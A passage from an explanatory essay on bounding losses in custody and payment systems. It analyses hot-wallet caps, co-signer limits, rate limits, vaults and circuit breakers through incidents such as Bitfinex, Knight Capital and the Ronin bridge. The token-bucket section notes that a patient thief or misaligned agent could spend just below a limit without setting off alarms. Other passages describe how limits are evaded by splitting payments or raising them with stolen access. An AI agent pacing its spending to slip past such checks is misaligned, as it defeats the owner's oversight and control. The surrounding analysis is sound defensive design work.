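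For a hot wallet, this means a higher cap could increase the number of thefts as well as the loss in each. The effect on the best cap is again moderate. If the theft rate rose in proportion to the cap, and were still 0.01 at a cap of 113, the best cap would be just over 90.

The assumption that the two wallets fail independently is more troubling. In the model, a theft from the hot wallet triggers an immediate refill, which is no more dangerous than any other. At a cap of 113, about three-quarters of all refills follow a theft. After a theft, a real exchange would be using its cold key while an intruder might still be in its systems, and it might be sending the new coins to a wallet whose key the thief already has. The intruder may even be after the refill itself. *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (Schneier, 2025) describes such an attack on Bybit in 2025, in which thieves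 took about $1.5 billion during a transfer from a cold wallet to a hot one.

An exchange can avoid much of this by checking where the coins went before it refills the hot wallet, and by replacing the wallet's key after a theft. The model doesn't pause refills for these steps, so it probably overstates the number of dangerous refills at a careful exchange. It also understates how dangerous each of those refills is at a careless exchange.

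### Putting less at risk in each refill

A refill of 113 coins puts thousands of coins at risk, because a single key or set of keys controls the whole cold wallet. Requiring several signatures doesn't change this, and Trail of Bits' *Safer cold storage on Ethereum* (2025) describes ordinary multi-signature storage as all-or-nothing.

Jain and colleagues call this a major shortcoming of the two-wallet system and propose dividing the cold wallet. In the simpler version, a "checking account" refills the hot wallet, and a "savings account" holds most of the reserves, which the exchange opens only when the checking account runs low. The "pyramid" extends this to a chain of wallets, each refilling the one before it. The exchange opens each wallet no more often than the one before, so it can keep the most coins in the wallet it opens least. If each wallet holds twice as much as the one before, the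 last holds about half of all the coins, and the last three hold almost 90%.

This helps only if the wallets are protected separately. Jain and colleagues warn that an exchange with *k* independent security systems, such as safes or trusted employees, gains nothing from having more than *k* wallets, because a thief who defeats one system gets every wallet that depends on it. They do not work out the best size for each wallet.

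Later designs divide reserves in a similar way. In the example in *Evolving Bitcoin Custody*, the owner withdraws from only one portion at a time, exposing at most 5% of the total. With 100 portions the exposure would fall to 1%, but the owner would pay more in transaction fees and use more of the limited storage on the signing devices. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) also recommends dividing the funds and releasing them at a limited rate, so that a recovery procedure still protects most of them while a small part is in use.

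Dividing the reserves this way may matter more to an exchange than the exact cap on its hot wallet. If a refill exposed only a tenth of the reserves, a thief who struck during the refill would take only that tenth, and the exchange would have much less reason to keep extra coins online to avoid refilling.

### Shoreline: setting the cap from trading records

Zhang, Zhu and Zhou (2020) objected in *Shoreline* that Jain and colleagues had ignored the differences between exchanges. They instead trained a neural network to set caps from an exchange's own records. An unnamed exchange supplied records of trades, deposits and withdrawals for ten cryptocurrencies from December 2018 to May 2019. The network used six days of records to set each currency's cap for the following day.

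During training, the network tried to minimise a penalty with two parts, added up over all the currencies:

max(0, *n* − μ)² + αμ².

Here *n* is a currency's net withdrawals (withdrawals minus deposits, or zero if deposits were larger). The first part penalises a cap too small to cover them, which would force an extra refill. The second penalises keeping any coins online. The weight α is larger the more the exchange worries about theft. If *n* were known in advance, the best cap would be *n*/(1 + α), which is 91% of net withdrawals when α is 0.1 and 9% when α is 10.

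For testing, Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty without the squares. They compared Shoreline with simpler methods, including one that set each cap at the historical average of net withdrawals. With α at 0.1, Shoreline's average penalty was 0.050, against 0.063 for the historical average. A version of the network that used only trading records also scored 0.050. With α at 10, the gap between Shoreline and the historical average was much larger, 0.240 against 0.753.

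The results for high α are less impressive than they look, because an exchange that kept nothing online would have beaten Shoreline's 0.240 at α = 10 using no machine learning. Without the squares, a coin kept online adds α to the penalty and can remove at most 1, so keeping nothing online gives the best score whenever α is above 1. The penalty for an empty hot wallet is the average net withdrawals, whatever α is, so it can't be more than 0.143, Shoreline's penalty at α = 3.

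The results for low α are more useful. Zhang and colleagues also tested the exchange's main currency with α at 0.1, counting the coins in the hot wallet each hour and those left unused at the end of the day. Shoreline had the lowest figures of the trained models. All the trained models kept the daily chance of an unplanned refill below 5%, compared with around 50% for the historical average. This is decent evidence that an exchange can use its records to keep fewer idle coins online without running out more often.

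The test contained no thefts, so it provides little evidence about how much protection the exchange should have. In Jain and colleagues' model, that amount depends on theft rates they made up, and in Shoreline it depends on α. Zhang and colleagues set α at 0.1 because they thought an exchange could manage one regular refill a day and would need few extra ones at that setting.

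## 2016 to 2019: limits written into signing rules and into law

If an exchange enforces a limit only on its own servers, a thief who controls those servers can switch it off. Some exchanges therefore gave part of the signing to a second company, which would sign only payments within agreed limits. Governments later set legal limits on how much of their customers' money exchanges could keep online.

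### A second signature with conditions attached

A multi-signature wallet that requires *m* signatures out of *n* can survive the theft of *m* − 1 keys and the loss of *n* − *m*, if the keys are kept in different places. If it requires two out of three and two of the keys are on the same laptop, a thief who steals the laptop can spend the funds.

Such a wallet limits how much can be lost only if one of the signers refuses to sign above a certain amount. BitGo, a security company, provided this service to Bitfinex, one of the world's largest exchanges. According to *Inadequate OpSec* (2022), a post on DSHR's Blog, Bitfinex sent each payment to BitGo through a private API, and BitGo signed it if the payment complied with BitGo's policy for that address.

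Suppose the policy allows 100 bitcoins a day. The exchange signs a payment of 30 in the morning and another of 60 at noon, and the co-signer approves both. A payment of 20 in the afternoon would bring the total to 110, so the co-signer doesn't sign, and the Bitcoin network rejects the payment because it has only one signature. A thief who took over the exchange's servers and copied its key could steal at most 100 bitcoins a day.

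The network checks the signatures but not the limit, which only the co-signer's software enforces. A thief can therefore get around the limit by stealing a second key, which makes the co-signer unnecessary, or by changing the policy.

### Bitfinex, August 2016

On 2 August 2016 a thief made more than 2,000 unauthorised transfers from Bitfinex, totalling 119,754 bitcoins. They were then worth about $71 million, according to the *Statement of Facts* by Janczewski, an investigator at the US tax authority. The theft took little more than three hours, and nobody noticed until the coins were gone.

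Bitfinex kept customers' bitcoins in separate multi-signature addresses instead of one pool, and the thief emptied about 2,000 of these addresses. Dividing the coins gave little protection because the same systems at Bitfinex and BitGo approved payments from every address. Jain and colleagues had warned that extra wallets don't help unless each has its own security.

The thief, Ilya Lichtenstein, pleaded guilty in 2023 to conspiring to launder the coins and received a five-year sentence. According to the IRS's *Bitfinex hacker sentenced in money laundering conspiracy involving billions in stolen cryptocurrency*, he broke into Bitfinex's network, fraudulently authorised the transfers and deleted access credentials and log files to hide what he had done. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) quotes a plea record stating that he had gained access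 to the keys needed to authorise transactions. Prosecutors could not charge him with the hack itself because too much time had passed.

The evidence about the limits is weaker. One version comes from Phil Potter, a Bitfinex executive whom DSHR's Blog calls "not the most reliable source". Potter said that Bitfinex could change BitGo's policies through the API. He said a bug let Bitfinex set global limits, which applied to all customer addresses, without BitGo's system flagging the change for human review. According to Potter, the thief found an account with permission to change these limits, set them very high and drained the addresses.

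The other account comes from a confidential review that Bitfinex's owner commissioned from Ledger Labs, a Canadian consultancy. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, obtained a version and described it in *Confidential Report Flags Bitfinex Security Lapses in Huge 2016 Hack* (2023). Significant operations required two of three security keys, but Bitfinex had put two of them on one device. The thief took two "security tokens", one linked to a general administrator's email address and the other to the chief financial officer's, and raised the daily transaction limit in less than a minute.

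OCCRP could not corroborate the review's findings, although Bitfinex did not dispute that the document was authentic. Bitfinex told the journalists that the analysis was incomplete and incorrect, and that negligence by others had led to the hack. It also publicly rejected the article's assertions and reserved the right to give a full account after the legal proceedings.

The sources also disagree about who held the keys. Potter said Bitfinex, BitGo and the customer had one each, while cryptonewz reported the day after the theft that Bitfinex had two of the three. But a thief with two Bitcoin keys could have emptied an address without BitGo, and would have had no reason to raise a limit. The stolen tokens were therefore probably credentials for giving BitGo instructions, and BitGo probably supplied the second signature for the stolen coins. Critics accused BitGo of "blindly signing" the withdrawals.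 BitGo said it had found no breach of its servers. This fits the explanation, because its software could have checked every payment correctly against a limit the thief had just raised.

In both accounts, someone with the right access at Bitfinex could raise the limit that was supposed to protect the exchange. Potter's version suggests that the designers anticipated this and required human review for some changes, but left one route open. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the same problem with O'Hara and file X, where checking who has access is not enough if O'Hara can change the permissions.

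Bitfinex's customers were trading about 600,000 bitcoins a month, or 20,000 a day, and presumably withdrawing far fewer. Even a fixed withdrawal limit as high as 20,000 a day, if Bitfinex could not raise it by itself, would have stretched the theft over six days, and somebody would very likely have noticed by the second.

Ledger Labs also criticised Bitfinex for having no withdrawal whitelist, which is a list of the only addresses a wallet can pay. A whitelist would have stopped transfers to the thief's wallet if the thief could not edit it. Whitelists are easier to use for transfers between an exchange's own wallets than for customers' withdrawals, which often go to new addresses. Ledger Labs also found fault with Bitfinex for keeping no record of server activity outside the server itself, so Lichtenstein could remove evidence by deleting files on the network he had broken into.

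Bitfinex spread the loss across its customers, cutting their balances by about 36%. It gave them a token for each dollar lost, which they could later sell, redeem for a dollar or exchange for shares in its parent company. It also suspended its use of BitGo's tools and, according to CoinDesk, moved to hot and cold wallets. In 2022 US investigators recovered 94,636 of the stolen bitcoins, by then worth $3.6 billion, because Lichtenstein had saved the private keys in a cloud storage account. In 2025 Bitfinex and some of its former customers were still disputing who owned the recovered bitcoins.

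### Coincheck and Binance: with and without a balance cap

In January 2018 thieves stole a private key from Coincheck, a Tokyo exchange, and used it to take about 523 million NEM tokens belonging to 260,000 customers, according to Euromoney's *Japan's FSA defends approach after Coincheck fraud*. Fortune (2018) valued the tokens at ¥58 billion, or $534 million. Coincheck had kept them in a hot wallet. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the exchange lost almost all the customer assets it held, apparently meaning its NEM.

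Coincheck's president, Koichiro Wada, blamed the lack of a cold wallet on "technical reasons and understaffing", according to Coinspeaker's *Japan's Financial Services Agency to Fine Coincheck for Sloppy Security Management*. The exchange also did not use multi-signature protection, according to Finance Magnates' *Japanese Financial Regulator to Fine Coincheck for Subpar Security*. One stolen key was therefore enough to take half a billion dollars. Coincheck promised to repay most of the loss from its own funds, though reports of the share range from 81% to about 90%.

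Binance, another large exchange, had put most of its bitcoins out of reach before thieves robbed it on 7 May 2019. Binance (2019) announced that day that they had taken 7,000 bitcoins from a hot wallet containing about 2% of its bitcoins. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Steal $40 Million in Bitcoin From Cryptocurrency Exchange Binance* valued the stolen bitcoins at more than $41 million.

The thieves had used phishing, viruses and other methods to collect customers' login codes and API keys, which let software act on a customer's account. They waited, then acted through several accounts that seemed unrelated. The withdrawal, made in a single transaction, passed Binance's security checks and set off alarms only afterwards. The exchange then stopped all withdrawals for a security review that it expected to take about a week, and covered the loss from an emergency fund.

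| | Bitfinex, 2016 | Coincheck, 2018 | Binance, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | 119,754 bitcoins | About 523 million NEM | 7,000 bitcoins |
| Value at the time | $71 million | $534 million | $41 million |
| Main limit | A withdrawal limit, which the thief apparently raised | No effective balance cap on NEM | About 2% of bitcoins in the hot wallet |
| Share lost | About 36% of customer balances | Apparently almost all its NEM | At most about 2% of its bitcoins |
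| Who bore the loss at first | Customers | Coincheck promised to cover most of it | Binance |

If Coincheck had kept only 2% of its NEM online, the same stolen key would have controlled about $11 million instead of $534 million. Binance's figures imply that it held at least 350,000 bitcoins, worth about $2 billion, and the checks that failed there protected only a small part of that sum.

The cap limited how much the Binance thieves could have taken even if they had emptied the hot wallet, but it may not have been what stopped them. Binance's announcement didn't include how much the wallet still held afterwards, and the thieves may have run out of compromised accounts or lost their chance when withdrawals stopped. Binance also had enough money to repay its customers, which a smaller exchange with the same percentage of its holdings online might not have had.

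### From good practice to legal quotas

Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) ordered Coincheck to improve its operations three days after the theft. CoinDesk's *Coincheck Must Report on Security Failures, Says Finance Watchdog* quotes the agency as saying that poor management of system risks "had become the norm" at Coincheck. The agency also announced that it would inspect every exchange in the country.

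Japan then required exchanges by law to separate hot and cold storage. Under the amended Payment Services Act, in force since May 2020, exchanges must keep at least 95% of customers' cryptocurrency offline, measured by value. They may keep up to 5% online to serve customers, but must hold the same amount of the same currencies offline from their own funds. An exchange that loses everything in its hot wallet should therefore have the coins to replace it.

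South Korea's Virtual Asset User Protection Act took effect in July 2024. Its enforcement decree requires exchanges to keep at least 80% of the value of customers' holdings offline. Exchanges also need insurance or reserves, but only enough to cover 5% of the value kept online, subject to a minimum sum. In Hong Kong, the Securities and Futures Commission's 2023 guidelines require licensed platforms to keep 98% of client assets offline, except in limited circumstances that the regulator permits. The platforms must also have compensation arrangements that cover all client assets held online and half of those held offline.

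The differences are large for an exchange with $10 billion of customers' cryptocurrency.

| | Most it can normally keep online | Required cover for that part |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $500 million | $500 million, in matching coins |
| South Korea | $2 billion | At least $100 million |
| Hong Kong | $200 million | $200 million |

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation makes custodians liable for losses attributable to them, up to the market value of the lost assets. This gives them a reason to limit their exposure, but they can choose how, because the regulation sets no percentage for cold storage. Liability is a weaker incentive for a company that a large theft would bankrupt, because it could not pay the compensation.

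A percentage limit allows larger losses as an exchange grows. Under Japan's rule, a company with $10 billion in customer funds can have $500 million exposed to thieves online, almost as much as Coincheck lost. Its customers would still be much safer than Coincheck's were, because a theft of that money would take only 5% of the company's holdings and the matching coins would cover it.

If a quota for offline storage applies to the total value of all currencies, an exchange can meet it while keeping all of a minor currency online. Suppose 97% of an exchange's holdings are in bitcoin, all offline, and 3% are in a smaller currency, all online. The exchange would satisfy a 95% quota, but one theft could take every unit of the smaller currency. Japan's requirement to match online funds coin for coin addresses this problem better than the percentage alone.

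Like any balance cap, a quota doesn't limit total losses if the hot wallet is repeatedly refilled. A very low quota can also force an exchange with heavy withdrawals to use its cold keys more often.

### QuadrigaCX: when only one person has the keys

Legal quotas set how much an exchange must keep offline, but whoever holds the offline keys can still spend the coins or lose access to them. QuadrigaCX, one of Canada's largest exchanges, appeared at first to be a case of lost access. In January 2019 it announced that its co-founder and chief executive, Gerald Cotten, had died in India the previous month. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that customers feared his death had locked C$190 million of cryptocurrency in cold storage.

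Ernst & Young, the court-appointed monitor of the insolvent QuadrigaCX, found in its *Fifth Report of the Monitor* (2019) that only Cotten had held the passwords. He had told his family that he had set up a "dead-man switch", an automatic email that would send them the essential information after his death, but nobody involved with the exchange knew of any such email arriving. In February 2019 QuadrigaCX accidentally sent another 104 bitcoins, worth about C$469,000, to cold wallets that it could no longer open.

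But those wallets held little to lose. Ernst & Young identified six bitcoin cold wallets and looked up their history on the blockchain. Their combined month-end balance had averaged about 124 bitcoins over four years, with a peak of 2,776. Five had been empty since April 2018. From then until the accidental transfer, the sixth was used only to pass on bitcoins from another exchange.

The monitor found that large amounts had gone to accounts in Cotten's name at other exchanges. Two exchanges had received 9,450 bitcoins and 387,738 ether, Ethereum's currency, from QuadrigaCX wallets. Cotten used customers' funds to trade there, including as security for borrowed money, and lost substantial amounts. An account in his name at a third exchange received 21,501 bitcoins, but the monitor could not establish whether they all came from QuadrigaCX.

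*QuadrigaCX*, a staff report from the Ontario Securities Commission, attributed most of the customers' losses, at least C$169 million, to fraud by Cotten rather than to missing keys. About C$115 million came from trading on QuadrigaCX itself. Cotten opened accounts under false names, credited them with money and cryptocurrency that did not exist, and traded with real customers. When prices moved against him, he covered the shortfall with other customers' deposits. He lost another C$28 million trading on outside platforms and spent millions on his lifestyle. No court or tribunal tested these findings, because Cotten was dead and the company bankrupt.

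Cotten was a misaligned agent in the sense used here, since he had legitimate access to his customers' funds and used them for his own ends. Cold storage gave no protection against him. The exchange's software recorded the actions of some administrators but not of those with full privileges, and Ernst & Young learned that Cotten had asked for his own activity to go unrecorded. He could also create customer accounts without the usual identity checks. QuadrigaCX had no general ledger after 2016 and did not regularly compare what it owed with what it held.

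Requiring signatures from two of three independent people would have reduced both dangers in the cold wallets. Cotten could not have moved the coins alone, and the other two signers could have recovered them after his death. However, the rule would not have prevented the fake balances. QuadrigaCX's software processed cryptocurrency withdrawals automatically when enough coins were available, so someone who could invent a balance and trade it for real coins could then withdraw them like any other customer.

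Comparing customers' total balances with the coins in the exchange's wallets would have exposed the gap, as it would have at Mt. Gox. Once Ernst & Young had the cold wallets' addresses, it could check their contents in public records. Customers didn't have the addresses, and the Ontario staff found that QuadrigaCX had given customers false assurances about how it stored their assets. An independent auditor with the addresses and the customer database could have discovered years earlier that the cold storage was almost empty.

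## 2012 to 2024: rate limits, delays and automatic stops

An automated agent can lose more by mistake in under an hour than QuadrigaCX's customers lost to a dishonest executive over several years. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because it installed software incorrectly.

### Knight Capital's missing threshold

The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to a single server. Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. When it updated the router in July 2012, a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of its eight servers. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the flag that had once switched this code on.

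The old code had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the code. When the market opened on 1 August, the server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

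Knight did have a $2 million limit on positions in the account where these trades piled up, but nothing connected the limit to the router. Staff could watch the positions grow in a monitoring program, but it sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions reached more than 3,000 times the limit. At their average rate of growth, they would have passed $2 million within the first second, too quickly for anyone watching a screen to enforce the limit.

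According to the SEC, Knight had no capital threshold for the whole firm that would automatically block further orders. An SEC rule already required brokers to have one. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The SEC also criticised Knight's position limits because they ignored orders that had been sent but not yet completed. When a limit counts only completed trades, pending orders can push the position past it.

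When Knight noticed the problem and tried to fix the router, it removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and they began to misfire too. The firm had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight changed that desk's system but did not consider broader controls on erroneous orders. A firm-wide threshold would have applied to both accidents because it doesn't depend on what went wrong.

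The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first it had brought under the rule.

### The token bucket

Software often enforces a rate limit with a token bucket, which engineers also use to control traffic on computer networks. The bucket holds an allowance of up to *b* and refills at a steady rate *r* until it is full. Each payment uses some of the allowance, and the software refuses any payment larger than what is left. The "tokens" are units of allowance, not cryptocurrency tokens.

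Suppose an agent goes wrong, and someone detects this and stops it after a time *t*. It can have spent only what was in the bucket at the start, which is at most *b*, and what flowed in afterwards, which is at most *rt*. The loss is therefore at most

*b* + *rt*.

If *b* is $500, *r* is $100 an hour and detection takes six hours, the agent can lose at most $500 + 6 × $100 = $1,100. It loses the full $1,100 only if the bucket was full when the agent went wrong and the agent spends everything it can.

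| Time until someone stops the agent | From the full bucket | From refills | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| 6 hours | $500 | $600 | $1,100 |
| 1 day | $500 | $2,400 | $2,900 |
| 30 days | $500 | $72,000 | $72,500 |

Detection time matters as much as the cap. In the six-hour case, halving the bucket to $250 would reduce the maximum loss by $250, while halving the detection time would reduce it by $300. If detection takes 30 days, the size of the bucket hardly matters. Halving *r* has the same effect as halving the detection time, but *r* can't go below the agent's average legitimate spending without interfering with its work.

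The formula can also make a limit look safer than it is if the owner assumes a fixed *t*. The thief at Mt. Gox went unnoticed for about two years. A greedy thief who empties the bucket causes refused payments, which are a good alarm, but a patient thief or a misaligned agent could spend $90 an hour without causing any.

The documentation for Hyperlane, a system for moving tokens between blockchains, leaves out the *rt* term and gives the bucket's capacity as the most an attacker can drain. But the bucket refills at a rate that restores its full capacity in a day. With a capacity of $1 million, an attacker whom nobody stops could take $2 million in one day and $7 million in six. If ten agents have separate buckets, the combined bound is ten times as high.

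A simpler rate limit allows a fixed amount each calendar day. If the limit is $50 million, a thief can take $50 million at 23:59 and another $50 million two minutes later. A token bucket with the same capacity and daily refill would let through only about $50 million in those two minutes.

Whoever can change *b* and *r* can undo the protection, as the Bitfinex thief apparently did. Hyperlane lets the owner of a token route change its capacity at any time. Chainlink's *Rate Limit Management Overview*, which covers another system for moving tokens between blockchains, notes that changes take effect immediately. This helps the owner cut a limit in an emergency, but it also lets a thief with the owner's access raise one just as quickly. Delaying increases by a day, while letting decreases take effect at once, would remove most of this danger as long as someone was watching for unexpected increases.

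### Withdrawals that the owner can cancel

A wallet can also delay every withdrawal, even a small one, long enough for the owner to object. *Bitcoin Covenants* (Möser, Eyal and Sirer, 2016) proposed a Bitcoin wallet of this kind, called a vault. The vault relies on a covenant, a condition attached to coins that restricts where their owner can send them next.

A vault has two keys. The owner uses the vault key to start a withdrawal, which appears publicly on the blockchain but stays locked for a set time, such as 100 blocks (roughly 17 hours, since Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes). During the wait, the owner can use the recovery key, preferably kept offline, to cancel the withdrawal and send the coins towards a different address, with a new delay. If the withdrawal isn't cancelled, the coins can be spent once the wait ends.

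A thief who steals only the vault key can therefore start a withdrawal but not finish it, if the owner is paying attention. If the thief also has the recovery key, both sides can keep cancelling each other's withdrawals, so neither can get the coins. Möser and colleagues acknowledged that a thief might use this deadlock for blackmail, offering to release the coins in return for a share. They thought negotiating would at least expose the thief and give investigators a lead. According to Bitcoin Optech, a technical resource for Bitcoin developers, most vault designs let the owner either send the coins to a safer address or destroy them, so the thief gains nothing.

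Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog post explaining the proposal, argued that besides limiting losses, vaults would discourage theft, because thieves would expect to get nothing. This deterrent would depend on thieves believing that somebody is watching.

A vault can prevent a loss entirely, but only if the owner notices the theft before the delay ends. Suppose an owner keeps $10,000 in a vault with a 24-hour delay. If the owner notices a theft after six hours, the loss is zero, compared with up to $1,100 from the token bucket in the example above. If the owner notices after 25 hours, the loss may be the full $10,000, compared with up to $3,000 from the bucket. A delay therefore suits large, infrequent payments that someone can check individually, while a bucket suits small payments that have to go out at once. An owner who is often away can pay a monitoring service, called a watchtower, to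 look for unexpected withdrawals.

Bitcoin's rules still don't support covenants of the kind that Möser and colleagues proposed. As Wang explains in *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults*, people can imitate a vault by signing the permitted transactions in advance and then deleting the key, so that nobody can sign an alternative. But the network can't check that the owner deleted the key, and the amount of each withdrawal is fixed from the start. An owner who loses the transaction that begins a withdrawal also loses the coins.

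Developers have proposed several changes to Bitcoin's rules that would avoid these problems. One of them, BIP 443, would let the owner choose and publicly commit to a destination when starting a withdrawal. Wang points out that a watchtower could then check the address against a list of approved ones. In designs that leave the destination open until the delay is over, a theft looks the same as an ordinary withdrawal until the coins leave.

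### Automatic stops

Both Knight's monitoring program and a Bitcoin vault depend on someone reacting in time. An automatic stop, often called a circuit breaker, suspends payments by itself when they cross a threshold. In 2023, the developers Meir Bank and Philippe Dumonet proposed ERC-7265, a standard circuit breaker for Ethereum. They designed it for decentralised finance (DeFi), in which smart contracts hold people's money and lend or exchange it without a bank. Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* reports that DeFi services lost about $292 million in 85 security incidents in the first half of 2023.

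Under the proposal, a DeFi service sends its outgoing payments through a separate contract that tracks how much has left recently. If the total crosses a threshold, the contract either refuses further payments or holds them for a set period. Bank and Dumonet studied normal use of DeFi services and found that a service's funds rarely fell suddenly by more than 25% except during a hack. The thresholds are adjustable, and Bank told The Block, in *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks*, that a service could set a separate limit for each asset.

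With a 25% threshold, a thief attacking a service that holds $100 million could take about $25 million before the stop. In a token bucket, the allowance would start refilling immediately. A breaker that blocks withdrawals until someone has found the cause prevents further losses during the investigation. If withdrawals resume automatically, with the same percentage applied to what is left, the thief can take about another $19 million, then $14 million. After four rounds, more than two-thirds of the money would be gone.

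### Two thefts from the Ronin bridge

The Ronin bridge connects Ethereum to Ronin, a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Customers lock tokens in a contract on Ethereum and receive equivalent tokens on Ronin. To withdraw, they give up the Ronin tokens, and a group of computers called validators sign an instruction to release the originals. The contract is therefore like a very large hot wallet.

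In March 2022 the Ronin bridge had nine validators, and any five could approve a withdrawal. Ronin Network's *Community Alert* (2022) states that Sky Mavis ran four of them and the Axie DAO, the game's community organisation, ran another. In November 2021 the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf to cope with heavy demand. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody revoked Sky Mavis's access, so hackers who broke into the company could get all five signatures. The FBI attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

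On 23 March the attackers forged two withdrawals, of 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar stablecoin. Nobody noticed until 29 March, when a customer reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin Network admitted in *Back to Building*, its account of what went wrong, that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

The reported value of the Ronin theft depends on the date used to price it. kaicho's *Another Bridge Attack* put it at $551.8 million at the ether price on the day of the theft, and over $615 million at the price when Ronin disclosed it. Fortune (2022) gave $622 million.

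Ronin Network's *The Ronin Bridge Is Open* describes the new limits Ronin set when it reopened the bridge in June 2022. Withdrawals normally needed signatures from 70% of validators, and those of $1 million or more needed 90%. Withdrawals of $10 million or more also went through a seven-day human review. Withdrawals under $10 million could not exceed a combined $50 million a day, although an administrator could reset the count early. Ronin Network's *Withdrawal limits* lists limits for individual tokens. Human review begins at 4,000 ether or 2 million USDC, and the daily limits are 4,500 ether and 2.5 million USDC.

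A faulty upgrade to the Ronin bridge tested these limits on the morning of 6 August 2024. *Introduction to Ronin Network Bridge*, an analysis by the security firm Three Sigma, explains that Ronin skipped one of the upgrade's two set-up steps, which left the validators' total voting weight at zero. The contract calculated the required votes as a share of that total, so it required none, and anyone could withdraw without a valid approval.

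About 48 minutes after the upgrade, an automated trading bot withdrew 3,996 ether. Such bots look for profitable transactions that other people have submitted but the network has not yet processed, and copy them. Another withdrawal took 1,998,046 USDC about half an hour later. Ronin paused the bridge at 10:15, 38 minutes after the theft began. The bots' operators were "white hats", people who exploit a flaw in order to report it. They returned everything, and Ronin Network (2024) announced a reward of $500,000.

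| | March 2022 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Hackers obtained five of nine validator signatures | A faulty upgrade removed the need for signatures |
| Taken | 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC | 3,996 ether and 1,998,046 USDC |
| Value | $552 million that day, about $620 million at disclosure | About $12 million |
| Time until Ronin found the theft or paused the bridge | Six days | 38 minutes |
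| Who took it | North Korean hackers | White hats, who returned it |

The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) quotes Ronin as saying that the bridge limit "effectively prevented further damage". The amounts support this. The ether withdrawal was about 4 ETH below the threshold for human review, and the USDC withdrawal was less than 2,000 USDC below its threshold. Three Sigma's trace of the transaction shows that the contract compared the withdrawal with the review threshold and let it through because it was smaller. The bridge held over $850 million, so the bots took about 1.4% of it.

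But the limit does not account for the whole difference between the $620 million and $12 million thefts. Ronin's response was more than 200 times faster in 2024, when white hats alerted it to the flaw, which real thieves would not have done. The bridge also had 22 validators by then instead of nine, though this gave no protection once the upgrade had made their votes unnecessary.

A rough calculation separates the effect of the limits from that of fast detection. If the later token limits had applied in 2022, and the hackers could neither raise them nor get past the reviewers, they could have taken at most 31,500 ether and 17.5 million USDC over the seven calendar days from 23 to 29 March. At the price on the day of the theft, that is about $113 million instead of $552 million. If Ronin had also paused the bridge after 38 minutes on the first day, the maximum would have been about $16 million.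 Fast detection without the limits would have saved nothing, because the hackers needed only two transactions.

Ronin was also fortunate that the upgrade broke the voting rule but left the limit working. Both were in the same contract, so a different mistake could have disabled the limit too. L2BEAT's *Ronin V3*, a later profile of the bridge, found that three of five administrators could replace the contract's code with no delay. Anyone who obtained three of the administrators' keys could have removed the limits before withdrawing. Ronin has since moved to Chainlink's system.

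### Split payments and changing prices

A limit on the size of each payment is easy to avoid. If payments over $1,000 need approval, a thief can send a hundred payments of $999. A token bucket prevents this because it counts the total sent, as Chainlink's *How Rate Limits Work* notes. Ronin's daily limits also counted the total, so after the withdrawal of 3,996 ether, only another 504 could leave that day without human review.

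An attacker can also split a theft between assets or accounts that have separate limits. The Ronin bots took nearly the maximum amount of ether allowed in one withdrawal, then did the same with USDC, and left the bridge's other tokens untouched. The remedy is an overall limit on top of the individual ones. Knight had limits for some trading groups but no automatic limit for the whole firm.

An overall limit has to express different assets in a common currency, so it depends on their prices. If a limit is set in tokens, the dollar loss it allows rises with the token's price. Ronin's daily allowance of 4,500 ether was worth about $11 million in August 2024, and would allow a loss of $33 million if the price tripled. Chainlink's *CCIP Supported Networks*, from an earlier version of its documentation, describes a dollar limit, calculated from live prices, on everything leaving a network, along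 with optional limits on the number of tokens sent over individual routes.

A dollar limit and a limit on the number of tokens cover each other's weaknesses fairly well. If an attacker made the price feed show a tenth of a token's true value, the dollar limit would let through ten times as many tokens as it should, but the token limit would still hold.

### False alarms and deliberate ones

Honest users can also run into a limit, most likely when many of them want their money at once. In a small DeFi service, one depositor may own 30% of the funds, so an ordinary withdrawal by that person would trip a 25% breaker and stop everyone else's payments. *(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum*, an essay published by the investment firm Ethereal Ventures, calls this the most worrying feature of the ERC-7265 design. It also warns that DeFi users often combine several services in one transaction, and the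 entire transaction fails if one of those services has stopped payments.

One option is to delay payments above the limit instead of refusing them. Wormhole's *Rate Limiting* describes how another bridge does this: a transfer above the limit can join a queue and go through after a set time. Transfers in the opposite direction also restore some of the allowance, so heavy traffic both ways doesn't use it up. A queue delays thieves too, but it protects the money only if someone can cancel a stolen transfer before it goes through.

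The Ethereal Ventures essay suggests offering two versions of a service, one with a breaker and one without, so that customers who need instant access can accept a higher risk of theft. This seems reasonable for customers who understand that risk, though a theft from the version without a breaker could still damage the whole service.

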